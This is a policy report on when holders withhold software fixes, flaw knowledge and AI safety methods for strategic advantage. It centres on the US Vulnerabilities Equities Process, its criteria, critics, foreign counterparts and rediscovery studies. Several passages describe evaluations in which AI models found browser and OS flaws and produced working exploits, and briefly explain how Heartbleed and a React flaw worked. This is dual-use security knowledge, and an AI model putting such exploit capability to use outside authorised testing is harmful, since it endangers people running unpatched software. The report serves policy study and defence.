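# Withholding Safety Mitigations for Strategic Advantage: Lessons from the Vulnerabilities Equities Process

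## What can be withheld, from whom, and why

A mitigation is anything that makes a threat less likely or less harmful. Examples include software fixes, vaccines, safeguards on AI models, and methods of training models to behave safely. Whoever holds a mitigation can share it with everyone, share it with a chosen few, or keep it secret. Often nothing prevents sharing, but a government that knows of a flaw in a rival's software can use it to spy until the rival fixes it, and an AI company with a better way of making models safe may prefer to keep it from competitors. The largest AI companies now face such choices about knowledge of weaknesses too. In December, Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with its competitor OpenAI that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had told the US government, and would not publish its methods.

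The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is the US government's procedure for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a secret flaw or keep the flaw for intelligence and military use. People cite it as a precedent because it makes officials weigh a secret's value to its holder against the danger to everyone else who runs the software. "Equities" are the competing interests in that decision, such as defence, intelligence, commerce and foreign relations. Even the government's own hackers felt the conflict. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, recall that the National Security Agency (NSA) thought some of the flaws it held were so dangerous that it wanted to disclose them to the vendor, the company or project that makes the software.

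### One flaw, from discovery to fix

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect that lets an attacker make software do what its owner does not want. A case from late 2025 shows the usual course of events. React is a free code library for building websites, and some of its code runs on the website's server. When a visitor clicks a button, the browser sends a request, which React unpacks and turns into a call to one of the site's own functions. Lachlan Davidson, a security researcher, found a defect in the unpacking. Without logging in, an attacker could send a specially written request that made the server run any code the attacker chose.

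Until Davidson told somebody, the flaw was a zero-day, meaning that the software's maker did not know about it, so no fix existed. To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is working code or a method that turns the flaw into an attack. Researchers often write a demonstration version, called a "proof of concept", to show that the danger is real. A patch is a changed version of the software that repairs the flaw, but it protects only the people who install it.

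According to React (2025), Davidson reported the flaw on 29 November through the bug bounty programme of Meta, the company where React began. Such programmes pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Meta's researchers confirmed the flaw the next day. The developers had a fix by 1 December, but before publishing it they worked with hosting companies and with open-source projects that build on React to check the fix and put temporary protections in place. On 3 December they released the patch to everyone and announced the flaw, with a severity score of 10.0, the highest on the standard scale. They said they would publish further technical details only after the rollout was complete.

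Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes scanning and attempted attacks within hours of the announcement, before the details were public. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, says that a real public proof of concept appeared about 30 hours after the announcement, and that he then released his own. A patch to open-source code reveals a good deal about the flaw, since anyone can compare the old and new versions. Security researchers call a flaw an N-day when it is publicly known but many users have not yet installed the patch.

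Davidson and the React team practised coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the party that can fix the flaw, and the public learns of it after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between finders and vendors, stresses in its guide *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that disclosure is a process with several phases and audiences. CERT/CC says elsewhere that the aim is to reduce the adversary's advantage while the flaw is being repaired. A public warning without a remedy can increase that advantage.

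Coordinated vulnerability disclosure used to be called "responsible disclosure". That name fell out of favour because vendors and finders disagreed about what was responsible. Vendors thought it irresponsible to publish a flaw before a patch was ready, while finders thought it irresponsible to leave a flaw unrepaired for months. According to CERT/CC, the remaining disputes are mostly about when to disclose, how much detail to give, and whom to tell.

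There is pressure to disclose flaws faster. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Project Zero, Google's team that looks for software flaws, will shorten its disclosure window to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for flaws that AI finds, published in October 2026, which lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

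Retention is a holder's decision to keep a flaw or a mitigation secret. It always carries the risk of rediscovery, in which someone else independently finds the same thing and uses it.

### Four things a holder can keep back

In the React case, knowledge of a weakness came first. This knowledge helps attackers as much as defenders, so it is the hardest of the four to share widely. By April 2026, Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in other people's software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) declined to describe most of them because over 99% had no patch yet. They published hashes instead. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can read the document from its hash, but once the document is published, anyone can check that it is the one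 the holder had when the hash was made. The team promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so outsiders can check whether the secrecy ended on time.

A fix can be withheld separately from knowledge of the flaw. For about two days in December 2025, some hosting companies were working with React's fix while ordinary site owners did not know they needed one. A finished fix costs almost nothing to copy, and React's users could install theirs by typing a line or two, so expense is a weak excuse for withholding one. The main danger in sharing a fix is that it helps others find the flaw.

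Tools that find or block attacks are a larger thing to withhold. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs of Mythos Preview against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found a 27-year-old flaw that could be used to crash machines remotely, plus several dozen other findings. Anyone without the tool won't learn of the flaws it would have found for them, including those in private software that the tool's owner will never examine. However, the owner of an AI model can let others use it without handing it over, because customers send their requests to the owner's computers. The owner can therefore offer managed access, which lets only vetted recipients use the tool, often in tiers, and allows the owner to cut them off.

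The last kind is a method for making AI models safer, such as a training technique or a way of testing for dangerous behaviour. No single vendor can issue it as a patch, so each company has to build it into its own models. It mostly protects those companies' users and the wider public. Sharing it may also produce capability spillover, a gain in a rival's general AI ability. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably probably also makes it a better product. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed that AI researchers borrow disclosure practices from computer security and explore "sharing regimes that favor safety and security".

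Company commitments to share safety information with governments are still loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework as saying the company will "aim to" share relevant information with governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public. That information may include its mitigation plans, subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information". The assessment gave the framework half marks for information sharing because the wording was vague.

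### When one model does both jobs

Withholding a mitigation, such as a patch, leaves people exposed to a threat that exists anyway, while withholding a dangerous capability, such as a working exploit, stops the threat from spreading. This difference is clear for patches and exploits, but much less clear when the same AI model both finds flaws and attacks them.

In early 2026 Anthropic researchers used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for vulnerabilities in Mozilla's web browser, Firefox. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that it found 22 in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. The team then asked the model to exploit them. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced an exploit in only two cases, and those exploits worked only in a test setup that lacked some of the browser's normal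 defences. A model that is much better at finding vulnerabilities than exploiting them is close to a pure mitigation, but Ben Asher and colleagues warned that this gap was unlikely to last very long.

They wrote that on 6 March. On 7 April, Carlini and colleagues reported repeating the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times. Nobody had trained the model specifically to write exploits. The ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching.

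Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers instead of releasing it generally. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at building exploits as a primary reason. For a hospital outside the chosen group, this decision keeps a dangerous tool from people who might attack it, but also keeps a defensive tool from the hospital. A rule that orders holders to share mitigations and withhold dangerous capabilities would therefore require them both to share the model and to withhold it. Any useful rule for such a model has to address who gets access, on what terms, and for how long.

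### From whom, and for what reason

The most important audience is whoever can apply the fix, which may be several parties in sequence. React's developers could repair their library, but the frameworks built on it had to adopt the repair, and every site owner then had to install it. Allies come next, whether friendly governments or companies the holder trusts, followed by commercial or state rivals. The public differs from these audiences because it includes all of them, so a flaw published to the world also reaches criminals.

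One party can belong to more than one of these groups. If an AI company finds a way around the safeguards on a competitor's model, the only party able to repair the model is also a commercial rival. Under coordinated disclosure, the company should tell the competitor, but it may be reluctant to do so for commercial reasons.

Holders keep quiet for different reasons, but their silence looks the same from outside. Fear of helping attackers explains the secrecy around React's technical details. Another reason is the expense and labor of disclosure. Carlini and colleagues paid professional reviewers to check reports by hand before sending them on, so as not to overwhelm volunteer maintainers, and this checking was one reason so few of the flaws had patches. Companies may also worry about antitrust law, and an article in Lawfare surveys the concerns that arise when competing AI companies cooperate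 on safety. Embarrassment is another reason, since a vendor that announces a flaw admits to having shipped it.

The remaining motive is advantage over a rival. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that the leading AI developers, whatever they declare publicly, are private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors and gain market share. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post by a participant in a research programme, calls it "safety hoarding" when an AI company keeps useful safety research to itself for commercial gain. The post suggests that such a company may expect stricter laws and want an edge over competitors that cannot yet comply, or may want a reputation as "the only safe lab". The author cites several sources for the claim that companies keep some safety research internal. The companies' motives are harder to establish,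 and the author offers them as theories and calls parts of the post speculative.

### What counts as strategic advantage

A holder withholds a mitigation for strategic advantage when the holder gains from someone else staying exposed. Other selfish reasons for silence, such as saving money or avoiding a bad headline, are not enough.

One way to apply the definition is to ask whether the holder would lose anything if the exposed party got equally good protection tomorrow from another source, at no expense to the holder. If every React site had been safe on 2 December, the developers would have lost nothing, so their two days of silence were not strategic. An intelligence agency reading a target's messages through a zero-day would lose its access, so its retention is strategic. Withholding is also strategic for an AI company that counts on being the only safe one, because it would lose its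 advantage once a second company was equally safe.

The test needs a qualification for businesses that sell protection. A maker of security software also loses something when its customers find a free alternative, but it makes its money by protecting whoever pays, whereas a strategic withholder would refuse the sale. Some cases will still be mixed, because a company may restrict a model because it sincerely fears attackers and also benefit from the lead that the restriction gives it. The definition can then be used to identify the benefit, but not to prove that it was the reason for the restriction.

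Withholding a fix also exposes people other than the rival. A state that keeps a flaw in a phone's operating system secret may want to target only a few dozen people, but every other owner of that phone goes without the patch too, including the state's own citizens.

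## How the US government decides whether to disclose a software flaw

The VEP grew out of a plan to protect American computer networks. In January 2008 President George W. Bush signed a classified directive ordering several departments to work out how the government's hacking abilities could help defend the country's own systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies, led a working group on the question during 2008 and 2009. The group recommended a common procedure for handling newly found flaws.

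The resulting policy took effect in secret on 16 February 2010. The U.S. government released a redacted version, *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for it. The policy applied to flaws that the government or its contractors discovered and to those that companies or foreign allies passed on.

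For several years the agencies mostly ignored the process. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, spoke to the journalist Kim Zetter about this period for Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. He said that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed its flaws, and that it did so internally, without bringing the decisions to the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security policy. The agency with the most to gain from keeping a flaw secret was therefore deciding by itself whether to disclose it.

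### Heartbleed and the questions of 2014

In April 2014 researchers announced a flaw in OpenSSL, a free code library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. A computer connected through OpenSSL could check that the connection was still open by sending a short message, which the other computer would send back. The sender also stated the message's length, but OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one word, state that it was thousands of characters long, and receive whatever else was in that part of the server's memory, sometimes including passwords or encryption keys. The flaw, known as Heartbleed, had been in the code since 2012.

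Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it to collect intelligence. ODNI denied this. To make the denial credible, it revealed that the government had a formal process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws, and that the process favoured disclosure. *NSC backs disclosing software vulnerabilities* (2014), a news story from that weekend, reported that the government would withhold a flaw only for "a clear national security or law enforcement need".

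Two weeks later, Daniel (2014) published *Heartbleed*, a post on the White House website that listed nine questions he wanted an agency to answer when it proposed to keep a flaw secret. Six were about danger: how widely important systems use the product, how risky the flaw is if left unpatched, how much harm an enemy or criminal could do with it, whether the government would notice somebody else using it, how likely somebody else is to find it, and whether anyone can fix it. Two were about value: how badly the government needs the intelligence and whether it could get it another way. The remaining question was whether the agency could use the flaw briefly before disclosing it.

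Daniel wrote that there were "no hard and fast rules". He argued that a huge stockpile of secret flaws would not serve national security, but that giving up the use of such flaws entirely would deprive the country of intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack or expose other hackers. He did not explain in the post who voted, how quickly, or what happened when agencies disagreed.

### The charter, step by step

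Those details became public in November 2017, when Rob Joyce released an unclassified charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), which replaced the 2010 policy. Joyce had run the NSA's main hacking unit before he took over Daniel's job at the White House. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had begun publishing hacking tools linked to the NSA, and in 2017 other attackers used one of them, EternalBlue, to spread destructive software around the world.

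A flaw must enter the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" means discovered after the first policy took effect in February 2010, although agencies may submit older flaws. A flaw counts as publicly known if the vendor is aware of it or if anyone can find information about it in public sources. Some weaknesses fall outside the process, such as those that arise because an owner configured a device badly or because a product was designed without any security features.

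The agency that finds the flaw sends the executive secretariat a description of it, a list of the affected products, and a recommendation to disclose or "restrict" it, the charter's word for retaining it. The NSA runs the secretariat, which keeps the records and moves each case along. The secretariat has one business day to alert the other agencies. Those with an interest at stake have five business days to say so and to state whether they agree with the recommendation. Specialists from the interested agencies then try to settle the matter among themselves.

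The Equities Review Board decides whether to disclose a flaw. It meets monthly, or sooner in an emergency. Its members come from the Departments of Defense (whose delegation includes the NSA), Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, and from the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it cannot. An agency that loses the vote can contest the result through the National Security Council's ordinary committees, and the dispute can go as far as the president.

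If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that submitted the flaw normally tells the vendor, within seven business days where possible. In *To Patch or Not to Patch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Kenway and Garcia (2021) point out that this deadline is not binding. They would replace it with a firm limit of 14 business days, or 48 hours if criminals or hostile states are already using the flaw. They also want the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps companies defend their networks, to make most of the disclosures, because a spy agency may have no contact at the vendor and the vendor may not trust it.

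If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it must review the flaw every year until the board decides to disclose it, the flaw becomes public, or somebody fixes it. The review happens sooner if there is evidence that criminals or foreign states are using the flaw. According to Zero Day, the members then have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

The board also has options between disclosing a flaw and withholding it. It can limit how agencies use the flaw, tell allied governments in secret, inform the vendor indirectly, or advise some organisations on protecting themselves without revealing the flaw. For example, an agency could tell power companies to switch off a feature while continuing to exploit that feature elsewhere. But such advice, like a patch, may lead a capable engineer to the flaw.

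### The criteria, applied to an invented flaw

An annex to the charter lists the questions the board must consider, in four groups: defence; intelligence, law enforcement and military operations; relations with industry; and relations with other countries. Suppose, for example, that the NSA finds a flaw in Larkmail, an imaginary program for running email servers. The flaw lets an attacker read every mailbox on a server by sending it a specially written email. About 40,000 organisations run Larkmail, including American hospitals and town governments, and so does the foreign ministry of a hostile state.

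The annex lists the defensive questions first, and there are more of them than of any other kind. They begin with who uses the product, how much those users rely on it, what access an attacker needs, and how likely somebody else is to find the same flaw. Larkmail does badly on these questions because the attacker needs no password and a hospital's mailboxes contain medical records.

Other defensive questions concern whether disclosure would help. The board has to estimate how many users would install a patch, how soon, and whether attackers would learn the flaw by taking the patch apart. If 34,000 of the 40,000 organisations would install it within a few months and 6,000 never would, disclosure would leave 6,000 servers open to every attacker who studied the patch. Secrecy would leave all 40,000 open, but only if somebody else found the flaw. If each server counts equally and the board looks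 one year ahead, the two risks balance when the chance of rediscovery is 6,000 in 40,000, or 15%. Disclosure is safer above that figure, even without counting the victims who would have patched in later years, while below it the board could defend secrecy on purely defensive grounds. This calculation slightly overstates the case for disclosure because it leaves out the weeks before most users patch.

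The operational questions are what the government can do with the flaw, how valuable the targets are, whether another method would work, and whether disclosure would give away an intelligence source. In the Larkmail example, the NSA could use the flaw to read the hostile ministry's email. If the NSA already had an informant in the ministry, the flaw would be replaceable, but still valuable because the informant is slower and could be caught.

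Finally, the board asks how companies and other countries would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw. Larkmail's imaginary vendor is American and sells services to federal agencies, and an allied parliament uses the program. Both would be angry if they found out after an attack.

On these facts, disclosure looks like the better choice, because the flaw exposes many users at home and the government could get the intelligence another way. The NSA might propose a compromise based on Daniel's question about temporary use, in which it would read the ministry's email for 90 days and then tell the vendor. The hospitals would be at risk for those 90 days without knowing it. The same questions would point towards retention if nearly all of Larkmail's users were in the hostile state and an attacker needed a password first.

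The charter sets no weights or passing score for these considerations, so two boards could agree on every fact about Larkmail and still vote differently. The boards also may not be able to establish the facts. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to measure the risk from many flaws. It may know how many of its direct customers run a piece of code, but other firms build that code into medical devices and bank machines without telling Microsoft. The government knows less than the vendor about who uses the product, and it cannot ask the vendor without revealing that something is wrong.

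### Flaws the board may never judge

The board's power has a large gap. Governments buy some flaws from specialist sellers, often under a non-disclosure agreement, and receive others from foreign partners under similar terms. Paragraph 5.4 of the charter allows for these agreements, but its wording, as Kenway and Garcia quote it, is vague: the decision to disclose "could be subject to restrictions by partner agreements". That might mean that the board reviews such a flaw but cannot choose to disclose it. Zero Day describes these flaws as exempt from review altogether, although agencies must still report them to the board's chair. Congress seems to share this reading, since Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires a yearly count of flaws "excluded from review" under that paragraph.

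A seller wants a non-disclosure agreement when it plans to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption for flaws bought under these agreements may therefore remove from review the flaws that other buyers are most likely to have. Under the defensive criteria, those flaws have a stronger case for disclosure, because a flaw known to several parties is more dangerous to leave unpatched than one that only the NSA has found.

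Nobody outside government knows how often agencies use the exemption. The law professor Amy Gaudion cites an estimate that the NSA budgeted $25.1 million for buying flaws in 2013 and suggests that Congress should see the number and price of each agency's purchases. Kenway and Garcia would ban agencies from signing such agreements with commercial sellers, but would let them keep honouring requests from allies, who might otherwise stop sharing.

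Stricter rules on buying flaws would probably push more agencies towards buying access instead. Some companies sell access to a locked phone or a target's data without revealing the flaw they use, so the customer has nothing to submit for review or disclose. In 2016, the FBI paid an outside party to open an iPhone that belonged to one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. It said a review was impossible because it had not bought the technical details.

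### What the published numbers show

For years, the government's main evidence that the process favours disclosure was officials' statement that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws that go through review. As Zero Day notes, they gave no totals, so they could be keeping two flaws a year or two hundred. The figure also covers only flaws that reach the process, which leaves out any that an agency excludes under paragraph 5.4. It counts a minor bug in an obscure program the same as a hole in Windows, and it does not show how long agencies used a flaw before disclosing it.

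A December 2019 law was meant to produce better figures. It requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to send the congressional intelligence committees a classified annual report with the number of flaws submitted, disclosed and excluded. An unclassified appendix must state how many flaws the government disclosed and how many of those it knows have been patched. In 2022, Congress added a requirement to publish the appendix.

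ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* was the first to appear, when Senator Ron Wyden published it around the start of 2025. It covers fiscal year 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023), when the government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public. Of these, 29 were new to the process, and the board had considered the other 10 in an earlier year.

Those ten make up about a quarter of the total. The board had previously chosen to withhold them, so a flaw listed as "disclosed" may have been used as a weapon for a year or more first. Moussouris also infers that at each review, the members judged that the risk had not grown enough to stop using them. The appendix gives no reason for the change of mind. If the government disclosed them because it had caught someone else using them, that would be important evidence about how safe such secrets are.

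If the older 90% disclosure rate still held in 2023, the 29 newly submitted flaws the government disclosed that year imply about 32 submissions, with three withheld. The government also released ten older flaws that year, so its stock of retained flaws would have shrunk. But nobody has confirmed the 90% rate for 2023, and the calculation leaves out all flaws excluded from the process.

The ODNI appendix reports how many flaws the government disclosed, but it lists the number that have been patched as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect this information. This gap is strange because, under the charter, the disclosing agency is expected to follow up with the vendor so that the board can judge whether the response is good enough. When Zero Day reported on the appendix, it was the only one available, although the requirement to produce them dated back to 2018. The government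 does not seem to have released a count for any later year.

The best-known outside estimate, which is older, puts the NSA's stockpile of secret flaws in the dozens. Hackett (2016), in *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe*, reports that Jason Healey of Columbia University presented it at the Defcon hacker conference in 2016. Healey had expected hundreds. When he asked his audience to guess, most also said hundreds, some said thousands, and nobody said dozens. He based his estimate on interviews, public documents and budget figures, and had only "moderate confidence" in it.

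His estimate fits the 2023 count reasonably well, since a process that discloses 39 flaws in a year is unlikely to be adding to a stockpile of thousands. However, the estimate is ten years old and covers only the NSA. AI has also increased the number of flaws being found, and a board that meets monthly could not discuss Claude Mythos Preview's finds one at a time. Healey and Daniel argue that this increase requires changes to the process itself.

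### The main criticisms, and how officials answer them

Wyden's office complains that the numbers don't show how the board behaves. An aide told Zero Day that the public does not know how many decisions are unanimous, how often the agencies that hack outvote the agencies that defend, or how many cases end in an appeal. The official answer dates from 2014, when Daniel wrote that too little openness reduces public trust in the government, while too much "can make it impossible to collect the intelligence we need".

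Daniel's argument is much weaker for totals than for the details of a flaw, because a count of split votes names no product or target. Kenway and Garcia observe that the government already publishes yearly totals for National Security Letters, the secret demands for customer records that the FBI sends to companies. One fair objection to publishing the number of retained flaws is that, if it is as small as Healey thought, changes from year to year might help a rival guess at the state of the arsenal. Voting figures carry less of that risk.

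The NSA's job as secretariat attracts suspicion because the agency also has the most at stake in the process. Gaudion accepts that it has the staff and expertise, but thinks its presence makes companies expect a bias towards secrecy, especially after EternalBlue. She would move the secretariat to CISA. Kenway and Garcia prefer the Office of the National Cyber Director, a newer White House office, though they concede there is little public evidence that intelligence or military agencies have manipulated the process. The charter provides some protection against bias because the secretariat only handles the paperwork, while the full board makes the decision. But an agency that hopes to keep a flaw secret has the most power before the paperwork starts, when it decides whether the flaw needs to go to the board at all, and moving the secretariat would not change this.

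The public has no seat on the board. The Commerce and Energy departments may represent the industries they deal with, but Gaudion thinks they have not protected private companies well enough. She wants industry representatives with security clearance to take part or at least give advice. But a representative from one software company could then learn about unpatched flaws in a competitor's product. Kenway and Garcia would add officials responsible for protecting privacy and civil liberties.

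Congress requires reports about the process but does not require the process itself, so a president can rewrite the charter at will. The charter put the White House cybersecurity coordinator in charge, but the administration abolished that post in 2018, a few months after publishing the charter. Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine a new administration reversing the default, so that agencies keep flaws unless there is a reason to disclose them. The U.S. Code requires intelligence agencies to tell the congressional committees within 30 days if they significantly change how they choose flaws for review, but it does not give Congress the power to veto the change.

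Kenway and Garcia want a short statute that establishes the reporting duties and the ban on non-disclosure agreements but leaves the criteria to the White House. A 2017 bill, the PATCH Act, would have gone further, but Congress did not pass it. Gaudion prefers an executive order because she expects a statute to become outdated as technology and the market for flaws change. An executive order would be more formal than the present agreement among agencies, but the next president could easily cancel it, so it would do little about the danger Healey describes.

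Her proposal for audits is stronger. An inspector general is an official who investigates an agency from within the government and has access to its secrets. An earlier bill would have had the inspector general for the intelligence agencies audit the board's decisions every year. Gaudion would revive the idea, preferably with the inspector general of Homeland Security, and extend the audits to how each agency chooses which flaws to submit or exclude. Published totals cannot show how agencies make that choice, but an auditor could compare the flaws an agency actually uses with those it submitted, without publishing either list. However, an auditor is better able to find a broken rule than a bad judgement. If the board followed every step and still kept secret a flaw that it should have disclosed, the audit might find nothing wrong.

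Most broadly, the government replies that its critics underrate what it would lose. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) summarises the case Joyce made when he released the charter. He wanted to keep some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", and called weighing the risks and benefits a vital responsibility of the federal government.

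Some former insiders think the government already discloses too much. Matt Tait and Dave Aitel, who both worked in intelligence before founding security firms, called the process "broken" in 2016. In Hackett's summary, they complain that American hackers already work under more restrictions than their rivals, and that as encryption spreads, breaking into devices becomes the only way left to read a target's messages. Most of the other critics raise a different question, which is whether anyone can check what the government does. A government could accept Tait and Aitel's view in full and still publish its voting figures.

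### The British and Australian versions

Britain published its Equities Process in November 2018, and Australia followed in 2019 with its *Responsible Release Principles for Cyber Security Vulnerabilities*. Both start, like the American charter, from a presumption that the government will disclose. They differ from it mainly in who decides. The American board includes departments for trade, finance, energy and diplomacy. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, runs the British process, although other departments send representatives to the board. The National Cyber Security Centre, which defends British networks, has a leading role but is part of GCHQ. Australia's principles come from the Australian Signals Directorate, which, like GCHQ, is responsible for both hacking and defence.

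Keeping the decision inside one agency makes it faster and brings the technical experts together. It also puts the arguments for and against disclosure under one agency head, much as they were at the NSA between 2010 and 2013. Australia has a standing Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security with legal power to examine the Directorate's records, a safeguard that American reformers are still asking for.

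Kenway and Garcia call the US process the most mature of its kind. They want the US government to press its allies to adopt similar processes, partly because a government that tells an ally about a secret flaw depends on that ally's rules for withholding or disclosing it. When Kenway and Garcia wrote, most US allies had published no such rules.

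## The argument for keeping a flaw secret, premise by premise

Officials who defend the flaws their agencies keep, and insiders who think the government discloses too many, rely on much the same argument. It has four premises:

1. The flaw yields something valuable that no substitute would give.
2. Nobody hostile has the flaw or will find it soon.
3. The holder can stop others from stealing or copying it.
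4. The harm to the people left without a patch is smaller than the gain.

Keeping a flaw secret brings less gain if there is an easy substitute for it, and more harm if someone else steals or rediscovers it. Nobody can weigh the harm against the gain without first settling whether a substitute exists and how likely theft and rediscovery are.

### Whether a substitute would do

Some operations do need a zero-day. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, relied on four in Microsoft's software. An attacker has few other ways into a target that installs every patch promptly.

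Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, point out that most attacks use publicly known flaws rather than zero-days, and that many attackers trick people into giving away confidential information. But they also conclude that a serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. In the records they studied, the median time to turn a newly found flaw into a working exploit was 22 days. Not every exploit in a stockpile gets used. One team of developers said that 99% of its exploits went to customers, and another said closer to 50%.

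The first flaw an agency holds in a product is probably worth much more to it than the fifth. Ablon and Bogart think a few spares may be enough, and that the holder could give the rest to the vendor. But a published flaw attracts researchers to the same part of the code, where they may find the one the holder kept. Ablon and Bogart suggest that holders work out a "cut-off radius", a minimum distance in the code between the flaws they disclose and the flaws they keep.

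The need may also be temporary. One team said its customers were happy if an exploit stayed secret for at least 12 months. This supports Daniel's idea of using a flaw briefly before disclosing it.

Whether a substitute exists also depends on how many flaws the software contains. Patching one flaw out of six removes a sixth of them, but patching one out of six thousand makes almost no difference. Ablon and Bogart note that some people would see the small public gain from each disclosure as a reason to keep a stockpile. But the holder also loses little by disclosing, because it can find another flaw. Where flaws are scarce, a secret is worth more to the holder and a patch is worth more to everyone else. The number of flaws alone therefore favours neither secrecy nor disclosure.

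### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Before 2017, estimates of rediscovery ranged from under 1% to about 10%, and most came from research on other questions. Two larger studies appeared in 2017, and people still cite one to rebut the other.

Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private group that they call BUSBY. Governments use many of its products, and some of its researchers used to work for governments. They checked whether the flaw behind each exploit had since become public, and about 40% had by March 2016.

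Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so their full lifespans were unknown. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use when patients outlive a trial. It uses the time each secret had lasted so far without assuming that the secret ended with the study. For the 127 exploits with suitable records, they estimated an average of 6.9 years between BUSBY's discovery of a flaw and the flaw becoming public. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

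They then imagined a holder that checks its stockpile once a year and throws out the flaws that have become public. In the median year, it would lose 5.76% of its stock. If it checked every 90 days, the median loss per check would be 0.87%.

In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Matt Tait, one of the insiders who had called the VEP broken, welcomed the study for bringing "cold hard data" to a debate that often relied on anecdotes. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws live long enough, a board acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose anything from the NSA's stockpile.

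The data are weaker than this reception suggests. They come from one anonymous group, which removed another 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share. Outsiders cannot reanalyse the records, and a business that supplies exploits has an interest in showing that they last.

Ablon and Bogart also could not make the comparison they wanted, which was between the secret holdings of two rival states. They had only BUSBY's holdings, so they compared these with public discoveries, and they call the assumption behind this "weak". The public data would not include anyone who found a flaw and kept it secret. Those finders are the dangerous ones, because the vendor can fix a flaw that has been reported.

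In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used records that others can check. They collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical in severity, from four open-source projects: the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system, and OpenSSL, the encryption library in which Heartbleed appeared. They then counted the flaws that at least two separate parties had reported.

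The study's corrected overall rediscovery rate, published in October 2017, is 12.7%, with rates of 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. People often quote the range of 15% to 20% a year from the July version. The researchers corrected it after realising that some of Chrome's "duplicate" reports came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

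OpenSSL's rediscovery rate was only 3.5%, but its records are unreliable. Teams at Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found Heartbleed within days of each other, but the records credit only the Google researcher.

In the July version, Herr and colleagues had also combined their rediscovery rates with an estimate of the NSA's stockpile and suggested that rediscovery of flaws the government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped this calculation from the corrected paper, where they stress that nobody outside government knows how the flaws it keeps secret differ from ordinary ones.

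### Why the two studies disagree

The difference arises partly because BUSBY kept flaws that its researchers could turn into weapons, while vendors receive reports of all kinds of flaws, including ones that several people can find with the same free tool. Also, when a well-known researcher reports several flaws in one component, others start looking there, so two reports of the same flaw may not be fully independent.

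The studies also cover different periods. Herr and colleagues can see a second discovery only between the first report and the patch, because almost nobody reports a flaw that the vendor has already fixed. More than 60% of the duplicates in Chrome and Android arrived within a month. Their 12.7% is therefore the share of flaws that somebody else found and reported during a fairly short window, not a true yearly rate. It probably misses many rediscoveries, since criminals do not report what they find and finds made after the patch go uncounted. But it may also overstate the risk to an old secret that has survived the period when most duplicates appear.

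Much of the remaining gap comes from the choice of statistic. Ablon and Bogart found that half of the exploits in their survival analysis became public within 5.07 years. This corresponds to a constant yearly rate of 12.8%, almost the same as the Harvard figure. For a quarter to become public within 18 months, the rate would have to be about 17%.

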